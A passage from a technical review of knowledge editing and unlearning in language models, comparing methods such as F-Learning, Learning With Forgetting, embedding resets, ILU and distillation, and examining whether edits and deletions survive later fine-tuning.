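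### Do old facts get in the way?

The idea that forgetting first helps assumes that a fact is harder to learn when it contradicts something the model already knows. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J. Each model learned 2,000 facts and later 1,000 more, which either were about invented people, such as the mother tongue of "Sylvan Myrthil", or contradicted facts it had already learned. With full fine-tuning, the contradicting facts took twice as many passes over the data to learn as the facts about invented people.

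Learning facts that contradicted earlier ones also damaged unrelated knowledge. The smallest GPT-2 still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 questions correctly after learning 1,000 facts about new subjects, but fewer than 60% after learning contradictory facts, even when Clemente and colleagues changed only 10 to 100 facts. Training only the neurons that earlier learning had used least didn't prevent the damage.

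These results support the assumption, at least for small, old models. Part of the damage may come from the extra round of training that the models went through before they learned contradictions. More importantly, Clemente and colleagues never deleted the old answers before teaching the new ones. Deletion also changes the weights and could do as much harm as the contradiction it removes.

### F-Learning: subtract the old answers, then train

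Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, did try deleting first. Their method, F-Learning, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the old answers.
2. Subtract a multiple λ of the resulting weight change from the original model, which is task-vector subtraction.
3. Fine-tune the resulting model on the new answers.

The table compares F-Learning with fine-tuning alone. All the figures are for reliability, and both methods trained every weight.

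| | Before the update | Fine-tuning only | F-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, ZsRE | 43.70 | 81.02 | 84.65 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact | 18.47 | 65.99 | 69.53 |
| LLaMA-7B, ZsRE | 43.29 | 70.52 | 83.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, CounterFact | 21.61 | 32.13 | 56.39 |
| BLOOM-7B, ZsRE | 27.99 | 44.60 | 44.79 |

The gains range from 0.19 to 24.26 points. On BLOOM-7B, F-Learning hardly helped the model learn the new answers, but it raised locality from 63.74 to 69.26, meaning that fewer unrelated answers changed.

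The setup favoured F-Learning. Before the experiment, Ni and colleagues trained each model on the old answers for three passes, so that it would have something to forget. Subtracting the effect of more training on those answers may mainly have reversed this preparation. An ordinary model learned about Starmer from thousands of articles, so it has no recent training step to reverse. The "new" answers were also false, which ensured that the models didn't already know them. Even so, the models scored 18 to 44 before the update, probably because partly matching answers received some credit.

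F-Learning also had a setting that plain fine-tuning lacks, λ, which Ni and colleagues varied from 0.05 to 3 depending on the model, dataset and kind of fine-tuning. The largest gain, for LLaMA-7B on CounterFact, came from an experiment with a learning rate (the size of each training step) one-fifth of that in the others. If plain fine-tuning used the same low rate, it may just have needed more training. F-Learning takes about twice as long, so a fair comparison would give plain fine-tuning the extra time.

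Some of their examples suggest that learning a new answer doesn't always depend on forgetting the old one. When asked about the lichen family Ramalinaceae, LLaMA2-7B still gave the old answer after the forgetting step, but it then learned the new one. After the same step, it also still called a footballer a midfielder, and it then learned "goalkeeper" instead of the target answer, "winger".

### F-Learning on newer models

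Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues compared F-Learning with plain LoRA training on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026). The table shows how often each model gave the new answer to rephrased questions. In the first three rows, the models learned a whole dataset at once. In the last row, they learned successive changes to the same facts from AToKe, the benchmark of office-holders and their dates.

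| | Llama: LoRA | Llama: F-Learning | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: F-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 49.3% | 51.9% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
| ZsRE | 70.4% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| MQuAKE | 91.0% | 95.2% | 47.5% | 58.7% |
| AToKe | 97.5% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 87.6% |

Forgetting first helped in all six single updates, by 0.9 to 11.2 points. It made learning slightly worse on AToKe, which is the closest of the four to updating who holds a real office several times.

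With single updates, F-Learning also did worse than plain LoRA on general knowledge, which Nguyen and colleagues measured with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its scores were 2.5 to 4.9 points lower on Llama and 11.3 to 12.2 points lower on Qwen. Ni and colleagues had warned that subtracting an answer the model never learned could damage its other knowledge, which may partly explain the lower scores.

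After plain LoRA training, Qwen gave the old answer to only 3.6% of the rephrased MQuAKE questions. Correcting all of those would have gained F-Learning 3.6 points, but it gained 11.2, so most of the improvement came on questions that the plainly trained model had got wrong in some other way. The old fact might still have interfered with those answers indirectly. The CounterFact results fit better with F-Learning simply replacing old answers with correct ones, because old answers fell by 2.7 points and new ones rose by 3.4.

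Nguyen and colleagues' own method, CoRSA, lowers the old answer while it teaches the new one. It adds a preference loss to ordinary training:

−log σ(β[log(p_new / q_new) − log(p_old / q_old)])

Here p is the probability the updated model gives an answer, q is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss falls as the new answer becomes more probable relative to the old one. At each step, CoRSA also calculates its update from a nearby point in the weights where the loss is higher, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the weights affect the loss only slightly.

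CoRSA did better than F-Learning in every row of the table. On CounterFact, Qwen updated with CoRSA gave the new answer to 39.7% of rephrased questions and the old one to 1.3%, compared with 28.7% and 7.1% with F-Learning. Its MMLU score after the CoRSA update was 70.8, close to the original 71.7. These results show that a model can learn a replacement well without a separate forgetting stage, though they don't show how much each part of CoRSA contributes.

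Earlier updates can interfere with later ones. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the models on MQuAKE after CounterFact, plain LoRA's MQuAKE scores were 3.5 points lower on Llama and 2.6 lower on Qwen than when they trained on MQuAKE alone. F-Learning's scores were 4.8 and 9.7 points lower, so forgetting first didn't protect the models' ability to learn the next batch.

### Learning With Forgetting: unlearning during a new task

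Nobody knows in advance which old knowledge is harmful to a new task. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Learning With Forgetting, that estimates this from the model's own output. A developer could use it, for example, to teach a model school mathematics if they are willing to lose some of its knowledge of other subjects.

1. The model answers questions from the other subjects. These answers stand in for its original training data, which the developer usually doesn't have.
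2. The method gives each answer a conflict score.
3. The model trains on mathematics, and after every seven examples it unlearns one of the highest-scoring answers by gradient ascent.

To calculate the scores, Jiang and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model on the new task, which gives a set of target weights θ*. For each self-written text x, they then take one small training step from the original model and see where the weights, θ(x), end up. The conflict score is

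½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ(x) − θ*ᵢ)²

where Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how much weight i matters to the new task. Suppose a weight with F = 10 starts at 1.0 and has a target of 1.2. A text that moves it to 1.1 adds 0.05 to the score, while one that moves it to 0.9 adds 0.45. Texts that pull important weights away from the target therefore score highest.

The unlearning is deliberately weak. Each unlearned text counts 5% or 10% as much in the total loss as a text from the new task.

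Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with five sets of questions. The best version overall used texts for unlearning drawn from all four of the other subjects. The researchers also adapted F-Learning to the same problem.

| Accuracy on the new task | Fine-tuning only | Learning With Forgetting | Adapted F-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.71% | 21.08% | 17.29% |
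| School science (QASC) | 42.98% | 45.36% | 46.44% |
| Sentiment (SST-5) | 49.55% | 50.59% | 51.31% |
| Dentistry | 36.87% | 37.41% | 34.07% |
| Psychology | 46.42% | 50.10% | 42.75% |
| Average | 39.12% | 40.91% | 38.37% |

Jiang and colleagues give their gains as relative percentages, which makes them look larger. The 6.95% gain on GSM8K is a rise of 1.37 percentage points, from 19.71% to 21.08%. The average gain over the five tasks is 1.79 points. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

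Dentistry scores fell when the method unlearned only school science or only psychology, by a relative 4.53% and 4.10%, or about 1.7 and 1.5 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happened because the answers available to unlearn had low conflict scores. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, dentistry scores also fell by 3.06%, or 1.5 points, when the method unlearned school science.

The larger, 8-billion-parameter model also benefited. Its average gain with the mixed version was about 2.0 percentage points, slightly more than the small model's. Jiang and colleagues note that the larger model's relative gains were mostly smaller, but it also started from higher scores. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average gain was only about 0.5 points.

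### Forgetting first, or forgetting along the way?

Jiang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the order of forgetting and learning, keeping the number of unlearned texts the same and changing only when the model unlearned them. They tested each timing on 25 combinations of new task and forgotten subject, including the mixed ones.

| Timing of the unlearning | Combinations worse than plain fine-tuning |
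|---|---|
| After every seven new examples | 2 of 25 |
| At random points during training | 17 of 25 |
| All before training on the new task | 14 of 25 |

Forgetting first often made new learning worse, and occasionally much worse. When the model unlearned answers from all the other subjects before training on school science, its accuracy fell from 43% to about 11%. Jiang and colleagues think that unlearning first damaged basic knowledge that the new task needed. If so, mixing unlearning with training on the new task would help because the training can repair the damage as it occurs.

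The results for random timing are harder to explain. If the gain came from removing harmful knowledge, it shouldn't matter much whether the texts are unlearned at regular or irregular intervals. Perhaps several unlearning steps close together do more damage than the same steps spread out. Scores may also vary a lot from run to run, in which case some of the original gains could be due to chance.

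The model may forget the answer format rather than the subject. After learning GSM8K, whose answers are numbers, while unlearning multiple-choice subjects, the model often stopped choosing an option. It ended one answer about dentistry with "(6 - 2 - 2) = 2", but the reasoning before that was coherent, so it had mainly lost the answer format. Accuracy could also fall on subjects that were neither learned nor unlearned. Among the four multiple-choice subjects, average accuracy on these ranged from 17% lower to 5% higher than with plain fine-tuning.

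### Resetting embeddings to prepare for new languages

A language model's embedding layer is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which the rest of the network, often called the body, then processes. To adapt a model to a new language, a developer can keep the body fixed and train only a new table for that language's tokens, but this needs a lot of text. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (Chen, Marchisio and colleagues, 2023) reports that performance dropped sharply with fewer than 10 million tokens.

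Their remedy is to train the body with many different embedding tables, which should make it depend less on the details of any one of them. During pretraining on English, they replaced the whole table with random numbers after every 1,000 updates, about 125 times in total, and let the model learn it again without resetting the body.

Chen and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, and gave it only 5 million tokens of each new language. They then tested it on XNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and where guessing is right about 33% of the time.

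| XNLI accuracy | Ordinary pretraining | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 new languages | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Thai | 35.3% | 59.7% |
| Arabic | 41.2% | 59.5% |
| German | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| Vietnamese | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| English | 86.1% | 85.1% |

The average gain of 9.4 points is much larger than any gain in the task experiments, and the gains were mostly largest for the languages least like English. The model also adapted faster. After 5,000 updates it averaged 57.8%, while the ordinary model was still close to chance, at 37.2%.

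Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram (2024), in *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer*, tried resets on generative models of 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on Wikipedia in 12 languages, then adapted them to 14 more by adding new tokens and training only those tokens' embeddings and the output layer. They then trained the models to follow instructions in English. The models with resets did better than those without on six of seven multilingual benchmarks.

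Perplexity gives a clearer picture of what changed. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| 2.8-billion-parameter model | Original languages | 14 added languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 20.9 | 26.3 | 28.7 |
| Ordinary pretraining, then adaptation | 21.0 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Pretraining with resets, then adaptation | 20.7 | 24.9 | 28.4 |

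Resets helped with the added languages, but they helped more by preventing performance from falling in languages the model had never trained on. Results for translation into the added languages were mixed, and ordinary pretraining did better in the 782-million and 1.6-billion-parameter models. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't limit each language to 5 million tokens, so they didn't repeat the low-data test in which Chen and colleagues found large gains.

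Resetting the embeddings doesn't delete any chosen fact. The model relearns them from the same text after each reset, and anything stored in the body stays there. A model pretrained on British news with resets would presumably still name Starmer. The resets also have to happen during pretraining, so this method doesn't help someone who already has a finished model.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their method across languages, using versions of GSM8K. When the 1-billion-parameter model learned mathematics in one language and unlearned it in one other, results improved in all eight pairs involving English but got worse in 10 of the 12 pairs without it. For example, learning in Italian while unlearning in Spanish cut accuracy from 6.67% to about 4.3%. Unlearning a mixture of all the other languages improved every result, but only by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The changes in translation were tiny.

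### Long training can slow learning without any contradiction

A model can become harder to teach even when the old and new material don't conflict. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained generative models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

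At first, the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, began to learn it more slowly. The smallest ones slowed after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The decline began after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters outside the embedding layer. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For 7 billion parameters the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, though this extends it far beyond the models tested. The effects were also small, often around 1% of the learning measure.

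The same slowdown appeared in three small models trained on an even mixture of the eight languages, without abrupt switches. None of the internal changes that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured, such as larger weights or inactive neurons, fully explained it. Öncel and colleagues found that heavily trained models gained less from recent news, which may reflect a similar effect. If so, deleting a list of outdated facts wouldn't obviously help, because the slowdown isn't tied to any particular facts.

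Weight decay, a more general intervention, can make new learning easier. It reduces every weight by a small fraction at each update, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks.

Stronger weight decay during pretraining generally made the models better after fine-tuning. On six reasoning tasks, the best of the tested settings was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for one trained on 140. For the model trained on 140, a decay of 0.1 gave better predictions than 0.3 at the end of pretraining, but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also found less overfitting to the pretraining text with stronger decay. Like embedding resets, weight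 decay makes a model easier to adapt without anyone choosing which facts it should forget.

### Conflict, regularisation or extra tuning?

There are at least three possible explanations for a gain from forgetting. Deletion may remove a real conflict between old and new knowledge. Forgetting may also act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, and in that case forgetting harmless facts might work just as well. Or the gain may come mostly from the extra settings and computing time.

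Clemente and colleagues' results and a further experiment by Jiang and colleagues both make conflict plausible. In Jiang's experiment, unlearning the texts with the highest conflict scores gave better and steadier results than unlearning those with the lowest. But unlearning low-scoring texts didn't always do harm, and the conflict score is only a rough estimate.

Regularisation is a good explanation for the benefit of weight decay and perhaps for part of the benefit of resets. It is less convincing for Learning With Forgetting. Jiang and colleagues tried two existing regularisation methods, which averaged 38.94% and 37.96%, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. But those methods were designed for other kinds of model, so a better-suited one might have done as well as unlearning.

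Extra tuning is a serious concern for F-Learning because its λ is adjustable and its largest gain came with a low learning rate. Extra tuning could also explain some of the smaller gains from Learning With Forgetting, which used one of two unlearning strengths depending on the subject being forgotten.

A limited search found no study that deletes a set of outdated facts and then tests whether the model learns a new task, language or subject more easily. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues come closest, but they delete an old answer and then teach its direct replacement. Such a test would need four copies of the same model:

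- One unlearns outdated facts.
- One unlearns equally familiar facts that are still true.
- One gets the same amount of extra training on unrelated text.
- One gets no preparation.

All four copies would then train on the new material, with several random seeds and the learning rate tuned equally carefully for each. If the copy without outdated facts learned faster than the one without true facts, that would be evidence for conflict. If both learned faster than the other two, regularisation would be a more likely explanation. The test should also measure what each copy had lost, because a two-point gain on a new task doesn't justify a twelve-point loss in general knowledge.

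Until someone tests whether deleting an outdated fact makes its replacement easier to learn, faster learning isn't a good reason to delete it. A developer can replace Starmer with Burnham by training on the new answer and lowering the probability of the old one for undated questions, while keeping dated questions about 2025 in the retain set. For a new task, well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning is the right starting point. Learning With Forgetting may add a point or two, but it requires roughly one extra pass over the answers the model wrote itself and may worsen performance on other subjects.

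## Whether updates and deletions survive later training

Suppose a company updates the name of the British prime minister in an open model and deletes a withdrawn drug dose. A hospital then fine-tunes the model on medical questions that mention neither. Fine-tuning still changes the weights that hold both corrections, and nothing in the training loss penalizes undoing them.

### Edits after unrelated fine-tuning

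Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, inserted 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into four models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. They then trained the edited models on common-sense questions unrelated to the edits. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. These are the success rates for 1,000 edits from ZsRE:

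| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5–85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 81.7–84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5–45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5–55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.0–46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5–51.5% | 24.4% |

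The table gives LoRA and DoRA as a range because two of the paper's own tables disagree about which results belong to which.

Full fine-tuning caused the largest average relative loss, 38% compared with 29–30% for LoRA and DoRA. But this average depends heavily on Llama 2, which lost 74%. GPT-J lost only 4.5%, less than it did with LoRA or DoRA. The Llama 2 result may also reflect general damage to the model. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. Llama 2 models edited with AlphaEdit had a success rate of about 48% after full fine-tuning, however many facts had been inserted. The unedited model scored 20% in one test, so the rate should have dropped towards 20% if fine-tuning had brought the old facts back. A rate close to the 50% expected from random choice suggests that the model had lost both answers.

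Larger batches of edits usually survived fine-tuning less well. For MEMIT edits on GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA or DoRA lowered scores by about 10 points after 100 edits and about 30 after 10,000. Training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, did more damage than training on the common-sense questions in five of six comparisons, by up to 14 points. Medical and legal data are also full of facts, so training on them may do as much damage.

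### Why AlphaEdit's edits decay more

AlphaEdit usually lost more than MEMIT. With 100 edits to Llama 2, AlphaEdit lost 35.4 points under one of the low-rank methods, while MEMIT lost 9.7. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because of how AlphaEdit protects old knowledge. It writes new facts only in directions that a sample of old keys hardly uses. Fine-tuning data may hardly use those directions either, so fine-tuning could overwrite the new facts without raising the training loss.

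A weakness of this explanation is that plain gradient descent barely changes a weight matrix in directions that the training text's keys don't use, because the gradient is a combination of those keys. The damage may instead come from other layers. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer, "the United Kingdom" produces a slightly different key, and the edited matrix may no longer return the value for Burnham.

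An editing method's success rate can drop more than another's during fine-tuning and still end up higher. On GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, AlphaEdit started with a much higher success rate than MEMIT and was still ahead after LoRA or DoRA. A developer should compare the success rates after fine-tuning as well as the size of the drop.

### Failed edits that start to work

In a few cases, fine-tuning raised the success rate, as with MEMIT on GPT-2 XL in the table. One edit was supposed to make a model name English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward.

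Cheng and colleagues think that edits in the same batch can block each other. In their explanation, one edit raises the probability of "English" and another lowers it while promoting "Russian". Fine-tuning then erases the second edit, which lets the first take effect. A simpler possible explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to answer questions in the right form, and "English" is a common guess for a language. The edits that survived or started to work mostly had common words as their answers, which also fits this explanation. Asking the same question of a model fine-tuned without the edit would help to distinguish the two explanations.

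### Edited facts are more fragile than original ones

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well GPT-2 XL retained 50 edited facts and 100 facts learned in its original training. They made sure every edit had worked, then trained the model further on web pages, short factual sentences, film reviews or example conversations. They removed training text that shared keywords with the test facts so that it couldn't contradict or reinforce them.

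About 80% of the original facts survived later training, whether or not the model had been edited first. The edited facts generally survived at lower rates, even though the edited models had given the new answers a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the original facts. High confidence right after an edit therefore doesn't indicate that the edit will last.

How well edits survived also depended on the kind of text used in later training. ROME's edits survived best when the model trained on short factual sentences like those used for editing, but ROME's and MEMIT's edits survived worst after training on the other three kinds of text. Facts edited with MALMEN, which like MEND uses a second network to compute edits, lasted about as well as the original facts except after training on the short sentences. Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer because the model learned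 them from many different wordings, while an edit relies on a few layers and often on one wording. If they are right, an update learned from varied news articles should last longer than one calculated from a single sentence.

When an edit fades, the old answer often doesn't return. Wen and Zhang used ROME to edit the model so that it named Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 99.2%. After two passes of training on unrelated web text, its most probable answers were Intel (24.7%), Nokia (14.7%) and Google (8%), not Microsoft. A test that looks only for the old answer would miss such failures, as it would for facts that depend on an edited one.

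### Which layers to freeze

Edits survived later training better when it left the edited layer and everything before it unchanged. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, then fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40 of 48. The edited facts then survived just as well as the original ones. This makes sense because, with the early layers frozen, the question produces the same key and the edited matrix returns the same value. But freezing so many layers limits what the model can learn, and the model needs more training to learn the new task.

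Cheng and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They report that fine-tuning only the layers they hadn't edited erased more edits than fine-tuning all the layers. However, the comparison probably contains an error. The success rates it gives for fine-tuning all of Llama 2's layers, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to GPT-2 XL's in the main results. Llama 2's rates in those results are 61–66% after 100 edits and 52–57% after 1,000. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers left 72% and 60%, so it probably preserved slightly more edits than fine-tuning all the layers. The benefit was small, perhaps because some of the unedited layers come before the edit and shape its keys.

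### Deleted facts can return without any reminder

Deletions can fail in the same way. In *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text. Researchers call this benign relearning.

Later training can bring back deleted knowledge even when the text is about an unrelated topic. *BLUR* found that more closely related text brought back more, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that the sets of text differed in size, so some gave the model more training steps than others. With equal steps, the advantage of related text mostly disappeared. Filler text in mock Latin brought back about as much deleted Harry Potter trivia as text about Harry Potter did.

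The form of the sentences in later training seems to matter more. On TOFU, unlearning suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names that followed it. Training on the same kind of question about other authors restored the phrase, and the deleted names came back with it. Those names are invented and didn't appear in the later text, so they must still have been in the weights.

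The hospital faces this risk because its training data might contain hundreds of questions of the form "What is the recommended dose of [drug]?", none of which mention the drug whose dose the company deleted. Filtering the data by topic wouldn't remove these questions. Using LoRA isn't a safeguard either, because it brought deleted facts back faster than full fine-tuning did.

An easy precaution is to reword the forget set before unlearning. The paper used GPT-4o to write each question in varied forms, so that the model couldn't lower its loss just by suppressing one phrase. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, later training no longer brought the names back. The unlearning also did less damage, though answers about retained authors were still poor. Their word overlap with the right answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 when the original wording was used.

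### Unlearning that anticipates fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty during unlearning that is meant to make the deletion last. Their method, ILU, minimises

unlearning loss + λ (dL/dw)², evaluated at w = 1

Here L is the loss on an unrelated task, such as school mathematics, when the model's output is multiplied by a number w. If the derivative is zero, slightly changing the scale of the output wouldn't improve the model at that task. The aim is to make training on later tasks change the unlearned model less. The penalty controls only one direction of change, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

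They tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam about hazardous biology and computer security, using the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on one of six unrelated tasks, including mathematics, news classification and sentiment. Lower scores mean better deletion, and guessing gives about 25%. The last column averages the scores at three points during fine-tuning across the six tasks.

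| Hazardous questions answered correctly | After unlearning | During later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 63% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% |

RMU deleted more than NPO at first, but later training on unrelated tasks restored about four-fifths of what RMU had removed. Most of the deletion lasted with ILU, which adds a penalty based on unrelated tasks. One such task was enough to get this result, and three did no better.

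ILU's benefit was smaller on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where the score rose from 27% to 39% with NPO alone and to 30% with ILU. Unlearning took 118 minutes with ILU and 15 with NPO alone. TAR, an older method that simulates later fine-tuning during unlearning, gave about the same protection as ILU but took more than five days.

On deleted BBC news articles, NPO initially reduced the copying score from 58.4 to 2.5, but after training on a common-sense task the score rose to 57.3. With ILU it stayed at 0. ILU may have removed more than it should, since Fan and colleagues list a score of 20.8 for a model that never saw the deleted articles.

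### Distilling a cleaned model into a new one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. It should therefore not acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't show in the teacher's outputs.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested this with a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. The researchers made the model unlearn Korean, then trained a new network to match its outputs on text in both languages. The new network did well in English. When later trained on Korean, it learned the language much more slowly than the model it had been trained to match, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Results were similar when the researchers made a model unlearn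 multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The student also copies any mistake that the teacher's outputs reveal. If the teacher still answers "Starmer" to questions in French, and the distillation text includes such questions, the student will learn to do the same. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities, not from the actual next word in the text. Adding ordinary next-word training on old news could teach the student the outdated fact again.

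Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the paper also tries a partial reset called UNDO. Each of the student's weights starts at

(1 − α) × unlearned weight + αβ × random number

For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an unlearned weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α removes more leftover knowledge but requires more repair. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took and labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

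UNDO did less well on a real model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used.

These experiments removed whole abilities. Removing a single drug dose this way would make little sense, because it would cost most of what a new model costs. But developers often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway. Unlearning the dose first then adds little cost, and the small model may keep fewer traces of it than the large one.

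### What domain training removes by itself

Fine-tuning for a profession can also damage facts that nobody meant to change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured this question by question, because learning one fact doesn't make up for losing another. They counted the answers that changed from right to wrong, then subtracted the number expected from guessing:

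(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 14% of answers changing from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, so the estimated loss is 12%, not the 10% that the averages suggest.

| Model after specialised training | Known before | Lost | Gained |
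|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 74.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 60.4% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | 62.4% | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2, 8B | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% |

All the percentages are shares of the test questions, after correcting for guessing. By this measure, the smaller Qwen coding model lost about an eighth of what it had known, and OpenMath2 lost more than half. Models lost less after broader or lighter training. OpenThinker2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of subjects, lost 2.9%.

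Some of the apparent loss of knowledge after domain training is only a change in how the models answer. Coding models sometimes added code to an answer about a US president, or gave a number when the test required a letter. The knowledge may still be there, so a developer can't rely on domain training to delete an outdated fact.

Averaging the specialised model's weights with those of the earlier model didn't reliably reduce the losses. If the earlier model still had the outdated facts, averaging could also weaken the corrections. None of these examples used a medical or legal model, so the hospital would have to measure its own losses.

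### Correct the model before or after adapting it?

The evidence favours making small edits after domain training. Edits often decay during fine-tuning, and editing first can make the new task harder to learn. Cheng and colleagues found that edited models scored lower on the later task, in relative terms by 6–7% with LoRA and DoRA and by 15% with full fine-tuning, although results varied widely between models. They didn't test the opposite order, so the evidence for editing last is indirect.

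Editing last can damage the skill the model has just learned, as AdaLoRA-L did to a coding model in Liu and colleagues' tests. The retain set should therefore include examples from the new domain.

For a model that will go into use in a hospital, a sensible order is:

1. Do any large update on recent text first. It changes the model too much to leave until the end, and facts learned from many wordings may last longer.
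2. Train the model for medicine and do any conversation or preference training.
3. Replace the remaining outdated facts and delete those that have to go, using varied wordings.
4. If a smaller model is planned, distil it from the corrected one. Then round the weights if necessary.

The company in the example can't follow this order, because the hospital trains the model after receiving it. The company should make its deletions using varied wordings and a method such as ILU, and keep a list of edits for the hospital to reapply. It can also keep the new answers in a document store as a backup, since later training doesn't change the documents.

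Whatever order the steps come in, the developer should repeat the same tests after each one that changes the weights, and keep the test questions out of all training data.

| Test | Compare with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Undated questions about updated facts, reworded and answered freely | The model before this step | The old answer returns, or a new wrong one appears |
| Dated questions about the past | The model before this step | The new answer appears for the wrong period |
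| Unused wordings of questions about deleted facts | A model that never had the facts, after the same later training | The corrected model does better |
| General questions, scored one by one | The model before this step | Many right answers become wrong, even if the average is stable |
| Questions from the new domain | A model with the same domain training but no corrections | The corrected model does worse |

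The comparison for deleted facts follows *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies deletion in models that represent databases of facts as lists of numbers. The paper applies the same fine-tuning to the unlearned model and a retrained one, using data without the deleted facts. A hospital can't retrain a large language model for this comparison, but it can use invented control facts, as Yang and Yeung did. The hospital also needs the company's test questions, because it may not know which facts the company deleted.
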